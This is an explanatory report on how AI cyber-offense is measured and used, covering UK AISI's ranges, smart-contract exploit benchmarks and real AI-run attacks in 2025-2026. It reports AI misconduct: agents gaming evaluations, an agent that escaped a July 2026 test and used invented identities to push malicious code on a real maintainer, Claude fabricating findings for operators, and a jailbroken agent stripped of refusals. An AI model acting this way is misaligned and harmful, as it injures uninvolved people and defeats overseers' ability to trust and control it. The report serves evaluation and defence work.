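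Cooling Tower also shows how a failure can be misread. The April version of Mythos Preview failed there because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. It never reached the industrial equipment, so the test did not measure its ability to attack that equipment.

### A network with no planted route

The institute's early ranges were easy targets. Their designers had put in weaknesses that formed a route to the end, no one was defending the network, and an agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The April results therefore supported only the conclusion that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access. UK AISI said it would need ranges with real defenses to tell the strongest models apart.

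Zero Energy, which the institute made public on December 1, 2026, was meant to provide these. It simulates the internal network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute and the American security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include a dedicated computer for privileged administrative work, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on the machines that monitors for attacks.

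The most important change in Zero Energy is that its designers tried to leave no attack path and did not know of one, whereas The Last Ones was guaranteed to have a solution. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the aim is to find out whether models can discover and use an attack path in such a network.

The agents began with a connection to the network but no login details. Their only instruction was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section. The institute tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

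| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | – |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Most of the headlines were about that run, but the median is a better guide to what an attacker should expect. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months it took to build the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one. Nobody has estimated how long a human team would need.

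With twelve successes in twelve completed runs, the true success rate could be as low as 78%, which is still well above the best result on The Last Ones. Because no completed run failed, the cost per run is also the cost per success. The institute had expected the range to last much longer. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the defenses, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had seen none of these behaviors in its earlier ranges. It considers the result consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both models.

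The gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol was much smaller on tests of single skills. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September report by the security company Irregular, gives average scores of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol on separate network attack challenges. On finding and using software weaknesses, the scores were 100% and 85%. A model with an 85% chance of success at each of ten necessary steps would complete all ten only about 20% of the time, so modest differences on single tasks can become very large in a long attack. However, Irregular's challenges are not the steps of Zero Energy, and GPT-5.6 Sol may have failed there for some other reason.

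Irregular also concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to "successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the model's 11 successes in 11 attempts against a network built to be secure. The two organizations may mean different things by "hardened", or the model may have had more time in the institute's test. Faults in Zero Energy may also explain some of the difference.

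### The head start and the missing defenders

The worst of these faults was that the institute had misconfigured the network, giving the agents more initial access to internal systems than the designers intended. The agents still had no login details, but they started out more like an intruder with a foothold than an outsider. A completed run is therefore good evidence that the models can get from a foothold to control of the research systems, but poor evidence that they can break in from outside.

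GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time, so the mistake alone did not make the range easy. The institute plans to separate the two questions in the next version by starting some runs outside the network and others with a foothold inside it.

The second large gap is that Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no person or AI system to investigate alerts and respond. In April, the institute had said that its future ranges would include active monitoring and real-time response, but the first hardened range it has reported on has only the automatic protection. In the simulation, a slow run only costs more money. In a monitored company, an intruder who needs 42.6 hours gives the security team almost two days to notice. GPT-6.2 Astra's shorter runs might matter more because they would leave defenders less time than because they save money.

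Irregular's results make the lack of defenders in Zero Energy look more important. GPT-6 Astra scored only 52% on evasion, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, so the skill that had hardly improved is the one Zero Energy tested least. An agent that can take over an unwatched network every time could succeed much less often if each careless action prompted someone to investigate.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several smaller limits. The institute had turned off some of Windows' built-in security because it did not work properly inside the simulation, and the machines lacked the newest updates. The network was small and, unlike most companies' networks, had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. It is unclear whether this last limit made the test easier or harder, because a messier network takes longer to explore but also has more mistakes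 for an intruder to find.

### Before the first step and after the last

Cyber ranges leave out the beginning of an attack by design. UK AISI describes its ranges as attack chains that start at initial network access. In The Last Ones, the agent starts inside the network of a company that someone else has chosen. Zero Energy was supposed to make the agent do more of the breaking in, but the configuration mistake removed part of that work. Neither range has employees who can receive a deceptive email, so neither tests the skills that researchers tested on volunteers.

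Both ranges end when the agent has administrative control. A ransomware gang would still have to copy or lock the company's files, demand a ransom, negotiate, receive the payment and launder it without being traced. A gang selling the data would need a buyer. The scoring covers none of these steps, and an agent that leaves evidence on every machine gets the same result as one that leaves none. A complete run is end-to-end only in the sense that it goes from a foothold to administrative control. In the terms of the crime scripts, it covers much of the execution stage and none of the exit.

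How much of the scheme is missing depends on what the intruder wants. A spy who wants the company's research would be much closer to finishing than a ransomware gang, because the research is itself the gain and doesn't need laundering. The spy would still have to find the right files and get them out unnoticed, which the agents on Zero Energy did not have to do.

The $168 covers only the model usage for one part of an attack, under conditions that the institute had set up for the agent. It leaves out the cost of getting the foothold and of the later stages. It may still be a small fraction of what a skilled person would charge for the same part, so a gang that could already carry out the other stages could save a good deal. The institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

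### Cheating and computing budgets

A completed run is good evidence of an agent's ability only if the agent used the skills the test was meant to measure. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent would be cheating if it found a puzzle's hidden string in a file the testers had accidentally left accessible, instead of breaking into the target. A scorer that checks only for the string would record a success. Someone has to review the agent's actions to catch this, and a run can last many hours. The institute has since released a tool, Transect, to help testers follow an agent's work and check their interpretation of it against the record.

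The finding does not mean that cheating explains many of the successes. But cheating is a bigger worry for a puzzle, which one lucky shortcut can solve, than for a 32-step attack in which the scorer records progress along a known route.

Cheating is harder to define on Zero Energy because there was no known route to compare with. The agents' extra starting access came from a mistake in the simulated network. Real companies make mistakes in their networks too, so an intruder who used one would not be cheating. A mistake in the systems that run the test is different, because no real target has those systems. Testers can usually tell the two kinds of mistake apart when they have planned the solution themselves. If they ask a model to find a weakness that nobody intended, they have to decide afterward whether that weakness is part of the simulated company or a flaw in the test.

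Limits on computing have the opposite effect, making models look weaker than they are. Testers usually set a maximum number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and stop the run when the model reaches it. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still getting further as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens, and the institute expected it to keep improving with more. The Decoder describes older models such as GPT-4o as leveling off early. A fixed limit therefore understates the ability of new models more than that of old ones, and makes progress look slower than it has been. UK AISI found the same in a wider study of AI agents, where raising the limits changed both how difficult a task the agents could solve and how fast the best models seemed to be advancing.

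Results on Zero Energy can depend heavily on the token limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, while the institute had allowed 50 million for its hardest puzzles in April. Under that limit, at least half of the same 12 successful runs would have failed. A reader who saw only the completion rate would then have concluded that the model was unreliable, when it only needed more tokens.

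GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are ambiguous for the same reason. The institute notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, and calls its results on the range "a floor, not a ceiling". An offender does not have to stop at a tester's limit. On the Opus models, 100 million tokens cost about $85, so anyone expecting a large ransom could afford several times that amount. Extra computing helps only if the model is still making progress.

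### Real targets in July 2026

Testers try to give a model what a capable attacker would have, including internet access, to find out how much it can do. In July 2026, this led agents in one of the institute's tests to act against people who weren't involved.

UK AISI was comparing an old range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. According to its *Incident Report*, the internet connection was open so that agents could download tools, and the developers' misuse filters were off. In ten of the runs, an agent took actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

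Those rates may not carry over to other tests, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. This is also a problem for scoring, because attempts that build on earlier ones are not separate pieces of evidence about a model.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm, though it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

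Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It was trying to solve the range, which was hard. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led it to believe that no solution existed within the intended limits, but it behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed. It is unclear whether the agent understood that the people were real. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it reasoned that the website it was using was probably real, yet seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise.

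The incident included a part of an attack that the ranges leave out. The agent had to choose whom to deceive and then win their trust, and it failed to convince a real person who had not agreed to take part. One failure shows little about how often such deception would work, and no ethics board would have approved this as an experiment.

The agents had been acting outside the test since July 25, but the institute noticed only on July 28, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems. It stopped all the runs within an hour. It has since begun adding real-time monitoring of tests, finer controls on what agents can reach, and checks that a task can be solved by the intended route. Internet access now needs a specific justification. Other testers had similar trouble. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models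 from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

One alternative is to simulate the outside world as well. In September, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models had, this time in simulations. The other alternative is to disconnect the range from the internet. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from a network that had no internet access at any point, so the agents could not affect anyone outside it. They also could not look anything up or download a tool, as a real intruder would, so the agents in the 23 successful runs had a disadvantage as well as a head start.

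## Smart-contract theft and tests scored in dollars

The tests on simulated company networks end at administrative control, well before an attacker would make any money. With smart contracts, the break-in and the theft can be the same step. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, the shared public ledger behind a cryptocurrency such as ether. It holds money and pays it out according to its code, without an employee's approval. People use these programs to trade, lend and borrow, and someone who finds a mistake in the code can sometimes use it to take other people's money. In November 2025, a thief took more than $120 million this way from Balancer, a trading service.

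Testers can copy a blockchain as it stood at some past moment, including every balance, and let an agent attack the copy. The score is the dollar value of what the agent holds at the end, though no real money moves.

### Robbing copies of real contracts

Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench in December 2025, after a project for research fellows at Anthropic and the training program MATS. It consists of 405 contracts that real thieves robbed between 2020 and 2025. The agent gets a contract's code and has up to an hour to attack it. It succeeds if it ends with at least 0.1 more ether or BNB than it started with, depending on which is the blockchain's own currency. Each model had eight attempts at each contract.

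Ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts, for $550.1 million in simulated money. Descriptions of many of these thefts were online before the models' training ended, so thefts after the training cutoffs are better evidence. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of the 34 contracts robbed after the models' cutoff dates, for up to $4.6 million. Only 20 of the 34 were robbed after Opus 4.5's later cutoff, and it exploited 13 of them, for $3.7 million.

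Xiao and colleagues call the $4.6 million a "concrete lower bound" on the economic harm that such models could do. It's a lower bound only for an agent that someone has already directed to the right contract at the right time. Every contract in the set had a profitable flaw, and each copy dated from about the time of a real theft. The researchers acknowledge that they can't calculate profit because the results don't include the cost of finding vulnerable contracts.

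The agents also started with a million units of the currency, worth more than $1 billion at 2025 prices if the currency was ether. Some attacks need a lot of money up front. A real thief who doesn't have it can take out a flash loan, which the borrower repays within the same transaction, but arranging the loan is another step that can go wrong.

### A profit of $218

To include the cost of searching, the researchers ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts that had no known flaws. They selected these from 9.4 million contracts, using criteria that included public source code and at least $1,000 available for trading. Each model found two new flaws, and the resulting attacks were worth $3,694 in simulation.

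| GPT-5's search | |
|---|---|
| Cost of running the model ($1.22 per contract) | $3,476 |
| Simulated revenue from two contracts | $3,694 |
| Profit | $218 |
| Profit per contract exploited | $109 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that profitable autonomous exploitation is technically feasible. The search made a profit of about 6% of its cost, but it would have lost almost $2,300 without one of the two flaws it found, which was worth about $2,500. In June, when there was more money to take, the same flaw would have been worth nearly $19,000, and the profit would have been about $16,700. Two successes are too few to estimate what a typical search would earn.

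The cost will probably fall. The researchers consider their estimate a rough upper bound because they filtered the contracts only crudely, and they found that newer Claude models needed far fewer tokens for each successful attack.

Other people were looking at the same contracts, which is a bigger problem for a would-be thief. While the researchers were arranging to rescue the money at risk from the first flaw, an anonymous "white-hat" hacker recovered all of it and returned it to its owners. Four days after the agent found the second flaw, a real thief used it to take about $1,000.

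### The price of a race

Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, had already included competition in such a calculation. Their system, A1, gives a language model tools for reading contracts and testing attacks on a copy of the blockchain. They assume that an attacker and a defender both use A1 and are equally likely to find a flaw first. If a fraction ρ of contracts can be exploited, each exploit is worth V, and each scan costs c, the attacker's expected profit per scan is ρV/2 − c.

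Gervais and Zhou put the cost of a scan at $3 and assume that one contract in 1,000 is exploitable. An attacker then spends $3,000 to find each flaw but gets the money only half the time, so a flaw has to be worth $6,000 for the attacker to break even. A defender who reports a flaw typically receives a bounty of 10% of its value, so it has to be worth $60,000 for the defender to break even. If only one contract in 100,000 is exploitable, the break-even values rise to $600,000 for the attacker and $6 million for the defender.

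The same assumption would have turned the profit from GPT-5's search into a loss. With a 50% chance of reaching each contract first, the expected revenue is $1,847, which is $1,629 less than the cost. The agent would have needed a 94% chance to break even.

The formula assumes the attacker has only one rival. With ten equally fast competitors, including the attacker, the attacker's break-even value would be $30,000 instead of $6,000. The formula also assumes that both sides always succeed when a flaw exists, but A1's best model, o3-pro, succeeded in only 54% of its runs, on contracts already known to be vulnerable. Gervais and Zhou note that they leave out hardware and staff costs. They also leave out the cost of laundering the money.

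Attackers have the tenfold advantage over bounty hunters, but not over every defender. A contract's owner who scans it before launch protects its full value and doesn't have to find the flaw before an attacker does. With the same numbers, that scan pays for itself once the possible loss exceeds $3,000.

Speed also matters, though less than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, the success probability drops from 86–89% with immediate detection to 6–21% after a week. The first range is the chance that a run finishes before the historical thief strikes, while the second also includes the chance that the model finds a working attack. When both figures include that chance, o3-pro's success probability falls from 46.5% to 21.0%. These estimates come from only 19 thefts, and half of the flaws had been open for more than 24 days.

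### Finding a flaw and using it

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a benchmark, built with the crypto investment firm Paradigm, that separately scores how well AI agents find, repair and exploit flaws. The flaws come from 40 audits, mostly public competitions in which reviewers earn rewards for the problems they find. Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* gives the size of each test and the best scores at launch.

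| Task | What counts as success | Flaws | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Reporting the flaws that human auditors found | 120 | 45.6% |
| Patch | Stopping the attack without breaking the contract | 45 | 41.5% |
| Exploit | Draining the contract's money on a simulated blockchain | 24 | 72.2% |

OpenAI now reports slightly different figures, with 117 flaws and a top exploit score of 71.0%, from GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5, released about six months earlier, scored 33.3%.

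In EVMbench's exploit task, an agent gets partial credit for taking part of the money. The detection task also has a dollar score, which adds up the rewards attached to the flaws the agent finds, so it is closer to an auditor's pay than to stolen money. Claude Opus 4.6 led on this score with $37,824, according to MEXC's *OpenAI EVMbench Results* (2026).

A repair has to stop the attack and keep the contract working for ordinary users. Without the second check, a repair could pass by making the contract refuse every request. In *CyberChainBench*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs stopped the attack in 98.9% of cases, but also kept the contract working in only 1.1%.

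The launch scores for detecting and exploiting flaws are risky to compare because the exploit score covers only a selected set of 24 flaws. Agents exploited a larger share than they detected, but that may not mean finding flaws is the bottleneck. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the data and found that at least four "high severity" flaws in the detection task could not be exploited in practice. OpenAI also cautions that EVMbench uses a clean simulated blockchain, sometimes with stand-in contracts, and that heavily used contracts may be harder to exploit.

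Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, tested agents on 22 real thefts that happened after all the models had been released. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws it was graded on. Five agents then had up to six hours per theft to exploit the flaws, but none of the 110 attempts made a profit. The agents often lost track of how several contracts interacted, or gave up after repeated failures.

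a16z crypto's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?* describes a similar gap. The investment firm gave GPT-5.4 20 past thefts of a complicated kind. In every case where the agent failed, it had correctly identified the flaw but could not make money from it. Its success rate was 50% at first, but it had been looking up the real thief's transaction. Once the testers cut off data from after the theft, the rate fell to 10%.

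Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of 20 recent contracts on SCONE-bench, yet the newer Opus 4.6 exploited none of the 22 that Peng and colleagues used. The setup probably explains much of the difference. SCONE-bench allowed eight attempts and gave agents a large starting balance, whereas Peng and colleagues' agents had to obtain the tokens for the attack themselves. The contracts also differed, and Peng and colleagues' may have been harder.

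Newer models have at least narrowed the gap between finding a flaw and using it. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) updated SCONE-bench in May with 12 thefts reported after January 1, 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, again given eight attempts at each, exploited all 12, scoring $35 million.

### When the two scores disagree

Mythos Preview took about 75% more money than the next-best model. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of this lead to Mythos Preview being the only model that exploited all 12 contracts. One contract was exploited only by Mythos Preview, and another only by Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. Exploiting one or two more contracts can therefore put a model millions of dollars ahead.

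Huang and colleagues illustrate this best because they report both kinds of score for the same 200 contracts. Their success score is the average share of the real thief's profit that the agent obtained, capped at 100% per contract. They told the agents which function was faulty and what type of flaw it had, so the scores measure the ability to exploit flaws but not to find them.

| Model | Average share of the thief's profit | Total taken | Model cost per contract |
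|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | $57.4 million | $2.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | $25.3 million | $3.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | $45.5 million | $4.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | $24.2 million | $3.51 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37% | $44.7 million | $0.37 |
| GLM-5.1 | 25% | $35.0 million | $0.70 |

GPT-5.5 scored barely better than GPT-5.4 on the average share but took more than twice as much money. GLM-5.1 scored far worse than GPT-5.4 on the average share but took almost $10 million more.

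This can happen because the sums are very unequal. In the full collection of thefts behind the benchmark, the median thief made $49,000 and the mean was $2.1 million. The largest theft, at $513 million, accounts for nearly half of the total. SCONE-bench has the same problem, with two of the 19 contracts accounting for 92% of the $4.6 million. One contract accounted for $8.59 million of A1's $9.33 million total.

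Xiao and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between the complexity of a contract's code and the money an attack produced, which depended mainly on how much the contract held. Contracts that hold more money aren't necessarily harder to rob, so a dollar total is a poor measure of skill. The researchers concede that it's imperfect but prefer it because thieves care about the money, not the number or difficulty of the bugs they find.

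A success rate can also mislead. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by exploiting the same flaw more widely, yet each counts as one success. Gervais and Zhou report that A1 succeeded on 63% of an established set of 27 thefts, but four of its 17 successes earned practically nothing. Excluding those four, the rate is 48%. In another success, A1 took about $10,300 from a contract that had lost about $8.6 million to the real thief. Gervais and Zhou say they designed A1 to find exploits, not to maximize revenue.

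Trends look steeper in dollars than in success rates. On contracts robbed after the models' cutoffs, the best success rate rose 28-fold in about a year, from 2% to 56%, while revenue rose 920-fold, from $5,000 to $4.6 million. Xiao and colleagues estimated that revenue was doubling every 1.3 months, and Cheng and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. The growth in success rates is real, but the doubling times are fragile because they depend on when a model first exploits one or two high-value contracts. Revenue also can't keep growing at this pace on the May set, because Mythos Preview has already exploited all 12 contracts and a better model could gain only by taking more from each.

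### From a simulated balance to spendable money

Xiao and colleagues defend the dollar score partly by arguing that a success rate ignores how well an agent can "monetize a vulnerability". The dollar score measures some of this ability because SCONE-bench and A1 count only gains in the blockchain's own currency. An agent that steals an obscure token has to sell it in the simulation, and a large sale lowers the price it gets. In one A1 run, the agent obtained tokens that had no usable market, but it found another way to exchange them and ended up with 2.36 ether, worth $3,885. A test that stopped when the agent had the tokens would have missed this problem.

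The simulation covers less of what happens when the thief sells the ether itself. SCONE-bench converts the ether to dollars at the market price on the day of the original theft. Selling a few thousand dollars' worth would hardly affect that price, but a very large sale might, and news of the theft could also move it.

The simulated blockchain also has no competitors. On a live blockchain, people run programs that watch for profitable pending transactions and try to get a copy through first. An agent could therefore write a working attack and still lose the money to someone else.

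The thief may not keep control of the money either. Companies that issue dollar-linked tokens can freeze them, though nobody can freeze ether in the same way. Investigators can also trace stolen funds on the public ledger, and AI can help them. *AMLBench* (2026) tests agents on investigating real cryptocurrency laundering cases. In its three published cost examples, GPT-6 Astra used between 0.38 million and 2.74 million tokens, a small amount of computing for a current model. According to *CryptoFlowBench* (2026), earlier research on AI agents and blockchains had mostly studied contract code, not the movement of funds. Tests of theft are therefore further along than tests of what happens to the money afterward.

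A thief usually has to exchange stolen cryptocurrency for dollars or another national currency to spend it in the ordinary economy, and many exchanges check their customers' identities. None of the dollar scores deducts the cost of laundering. If laundering cost half the proceeds, the break-even value in Gervais and Zhou's example would double from $6,000 to $12,000.

Smart-contract tests get much closer to measuring spendable money than tests that end with a stolen password, because no bank can reverse the transfer. Obtaining passwords was seldom what held thieves back. The simulated total equals the thief's income only if the thief always gets to the money first and launders all of it at no cost. The total depends on fewer assumptions as an estimate of victims' losses, because victims lose their money even if the thief never manages to spend it.

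## Attacks recorded in 2025 and 2026 and the stages AI carried out

Tests of theft end with a simulated balance, but a real attacker has to deal with what happens after the theft. Since August 2025, AI developers and security companies have described real attacks in which an agent did much of the work, and they have called several end-to-end or fully automated. There is usually good evidence about how the agents broke in, but very little about whether the attackers made any money.

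### Extortion and espionage with Claude

Anthropic reported the first two cases, based on what it could see of attackers using its model, Claude. Its August *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) covers a data-extortion campaign against at least 17 organizations, including health care providers, emergency services, religious institutions and government bodies. The attacker stole their data and threatened to publish it, rather than locking their files.

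Claude worked on every stage up to the demand. It looked for vulnerable systems, broke into networks and took data. According to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025), Claude then used the victims' stolen financial records to decide how much to ask for, and wrote the ransom notes that appeared on their machines. The Japan Times (2025) reported demands of $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency. Setting the size of a ransom is part of monetization, and none of the cyber ranges tests it.

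One person directed the campaign. OODA Loop quotes Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, as saying that such an operation might once have needed a team, and that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". That fairly describes the range of tasks Claude performed, but Anthropic did not report that anyone paid, so the attacker may have received nothing. If all 17 organizations received one demand each, the demands totaled between $1.3 million and $8.5 million.

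In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss's summary of the report, the group attacked about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently, from mapping a target's systems to sorting the stolen data by its intelligence value.

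People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack. They decided when to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, whether to use stolen logins to get deeper into a network, and which data to take.

Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it claimed to have working logins that turned out to be useless, or presented public information as a secret discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

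The 80 to 90% figure is the share of the work that the AI did, not its success rate. Like the average number of steps completed on a cyber range, it is weak evidence of whether the AI could have carried out the whole campaign, because the remaining work included deciding whether to proceed and catching false results before they ruined later steps. Even if Claude could have made those decisions, the operators may have kept them for themselves because a mistake could have exposed a government's spying. The spies wanted the information itself, not money.

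### JadePuffer and the missing key

In *JADEPUFFER*, published by the cloud security company Sysdig in July 2026, Clark (2026) describes what he believes is the first recorded case of a language model running a "complete extortion operation" from end to end. Sysdig, which named the attacker JadePuffer, based this on more than 600 programs that the attacker sent to a server it had broken into. Clark mentions text planted there for the attacker to find, so the server may well have been a decoy, though he doesn't say so.

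The agent got into the first server through a publicly known flaw and searched it for passwords and keys. It then attacked its real target, a separate server with a working company database. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, and then deleted whole databases. It left a ransom note with a bitcoin address and an email address.

Clark makes a strong case that a language model was doing this. The programs contained comments explaining why each step was worthwhile, and the agent reacted to the planted text in ways that required understanding it. When one of its logins failed, it worked out the cause and issued a correct fix 31 seconds later, which is too fast for a person.

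He has much less evidence that nobody directed the operation. Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions, so it doesn't know who chose the target. It also never saw the agent steal the administrator's login for the database server, so it doesn't know where the agent got it. Someone may have stolen or bought the login beforehand and given it to the agent, in which case a person did an essential part of the preparation.

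Paying the ransom would probably not have recovered the files. The agent generated a random key to encrypt the records and displayed it once, but according to Clark it never saved the key or sent it anywhere. The agent evidently could see the output of its other programs, so the key might survive in its logs, but whoever ran it would have had to know to look there. The agent also deleted databases. It wrote in its code that the data was already backed up to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy.

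It is also unclear who would have received the money. The bitcoin address appears as an example in Bitcoin's developer documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. But the address also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, and its owner moves every deposit out immediately. Clark cannot tell whether the owner is the person who ordered the attack or a stranger, and reports no ransom payment.

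Other security companies were more cautious about the case. Brandefense (2026) points out that it rests on a single company's report, which no government agency or independent authority has confirmed. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) also takes a calmer view. Clark himself says none of the individual techniques was new or sophisticated.

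These details cast doubt on the word "complete" in the claim, but they don't suggest that Sysdig invented the attack. A test that checked whether the agent had encrypted the files and left a note would have recorded a success, even though the agent had apparently thrown away the decryption key, the only thing the victim would have been paying for. Victims would soon stop paying a gang that did this regularly. The attack still destroyed the victim's data, whether or not anyone profited.

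### What exploit_agent automated

*GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on November 16 by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, describes how attackers use AI. Its main case is a system the researchers named exploit_agent. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the researchers found the system on an exposed server, along with data stolen from victims.

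Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, writes that Google's analysts believe the attack was the first run end-to-end by AI, with no person involved at any stage of the intrusion. Otto also quotes a narrower claim from Google, that the attackers had managed "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation". The system watched for security updates to widely used software, worked out what each update had fixed, and attacked computers that had not yet installed it. In a crime script, these steps are only part of the preparation and the beginning of the execution.

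People built the system and set it up. One of its files contained instructions on where to enter the access keys for the AI models. The hackers are described as Russian-speaking because the code contains comments in Russian. The stolen data came from French websites in media, entertainment and education, which suggests that somebody chose the targets. The researchers also found programs for exploring a network and guessing passwords after a break-in, and one for removing the access that rival attackers had left behind. Otto does not say whether the AI or a person ran these programs.

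Someone took data, so the operation went beyond the break-in. Their purpose is unknown, and there are no reports of a ransom, a sale or any income. Google did not disclose how many organizations the system had successfully attacked. Google found that tools of this kind give up stealth for speed and leave a lot of evidence behind. This fits Irregular's test results, in which GPT-6 Astra had improved much more at breaking in than at avoiding detection.

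### Stolen card records and $5,000 of break-ins

Other reports from the autumn of 2026 describe single operators who used agents to attack many companies at once. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in September that one operator had automated more than 100 attacks, compromised 27 organizations and stolen over 600,000 card records. If each attack had a different target, at most about a quarter succeeded.

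A month later, *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) described a Chinese-speaking hacker who had sent agents against more than 1,200 online stores in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, discovered the hacker. Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) reported break-ins at more than 100 companies' websites for an estimated $5,000, which agrees with Harrison Dupré's figure of about $50 in model use per success. Roughly one attack in 12 worked, and the cost was about $4 per store targeted.

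These are probably two different campaigns. One has 27 victims and the other more than 100, and the named victims of the second have not reported losing card data. The tractor maker Deere said there was no indication that the hacker had reached sensitive information, and the household appliance maker SharkNinja said the site involved held none. But companies have reasons to play down a breach, and these are only two of more than 100 victims. Fagerland also observed a different user of the same hacking tool who stole card data. That user could be the operator with the 600,000 records, but the published figures are not enough to confirm or rule this out.

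*AI-Assisted Cybercrime Campaign Stole 737,793 Payment Card Numbers* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a third figure, from the threat intelligence company SOCRadar, for thefts from three payment processors in Spain, Britain and Russia. This campaign may overlap with the earlier one, so adding the totals together would be a mistake.

It isn't known whether anyone sold or used any of these cards. Stealing card numbers is a middle step in a scheme, because the thief still has to find a buyer or make purchases that go through before the bank cancels the card. Botnets once collected banking passwords faster than thieves could use them. Multiplying 600,000 by the going price of a card would therefore give a poor estimate of what the operator earned. At $50, a break-in is very cheap, but without a figure for income, nobody can tell whether the campaign was profitable.

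### BabidiGhost's 1,801 orders

The best-documented single operator is a French speaker whom SOCRadar calls BabidiGhost. SOCRadar found him because he had left his orders to the agent, his command history and about 10 gigabytes of stolen data on a server open to the internet.

ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* summarizes SOCRadar's first report, from November 20. Over nine days, the attacker typed 1,801 plain-language orders to an agent whose refusals had been largely disabled. The agent wrote the attack programs, looked for weaknesses and carried out the thefts. It went after more than 50 targets, mostly in Belgium, France and Switzerland. SOCRadar studied 14 of them closely and found that two were breached, three were partly breached, four withstood the attack and five were only scouted. The stolen data included an insurer's customer database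 and the archives of at least 13 Belgian municipalities.

The operator had little skill, and ThreatRoundup describes him as unable to find his own output files. But he gave the agent 1,801 orders, about 200 a day, and the agent sent only 5,779 requests to its model in the same period, about three for every order. So the AI supplied the technical ability while a person kept telling it what to do next. The division of labor was very different with exploit_agent, although both cases appear in headlines as AI hacking.

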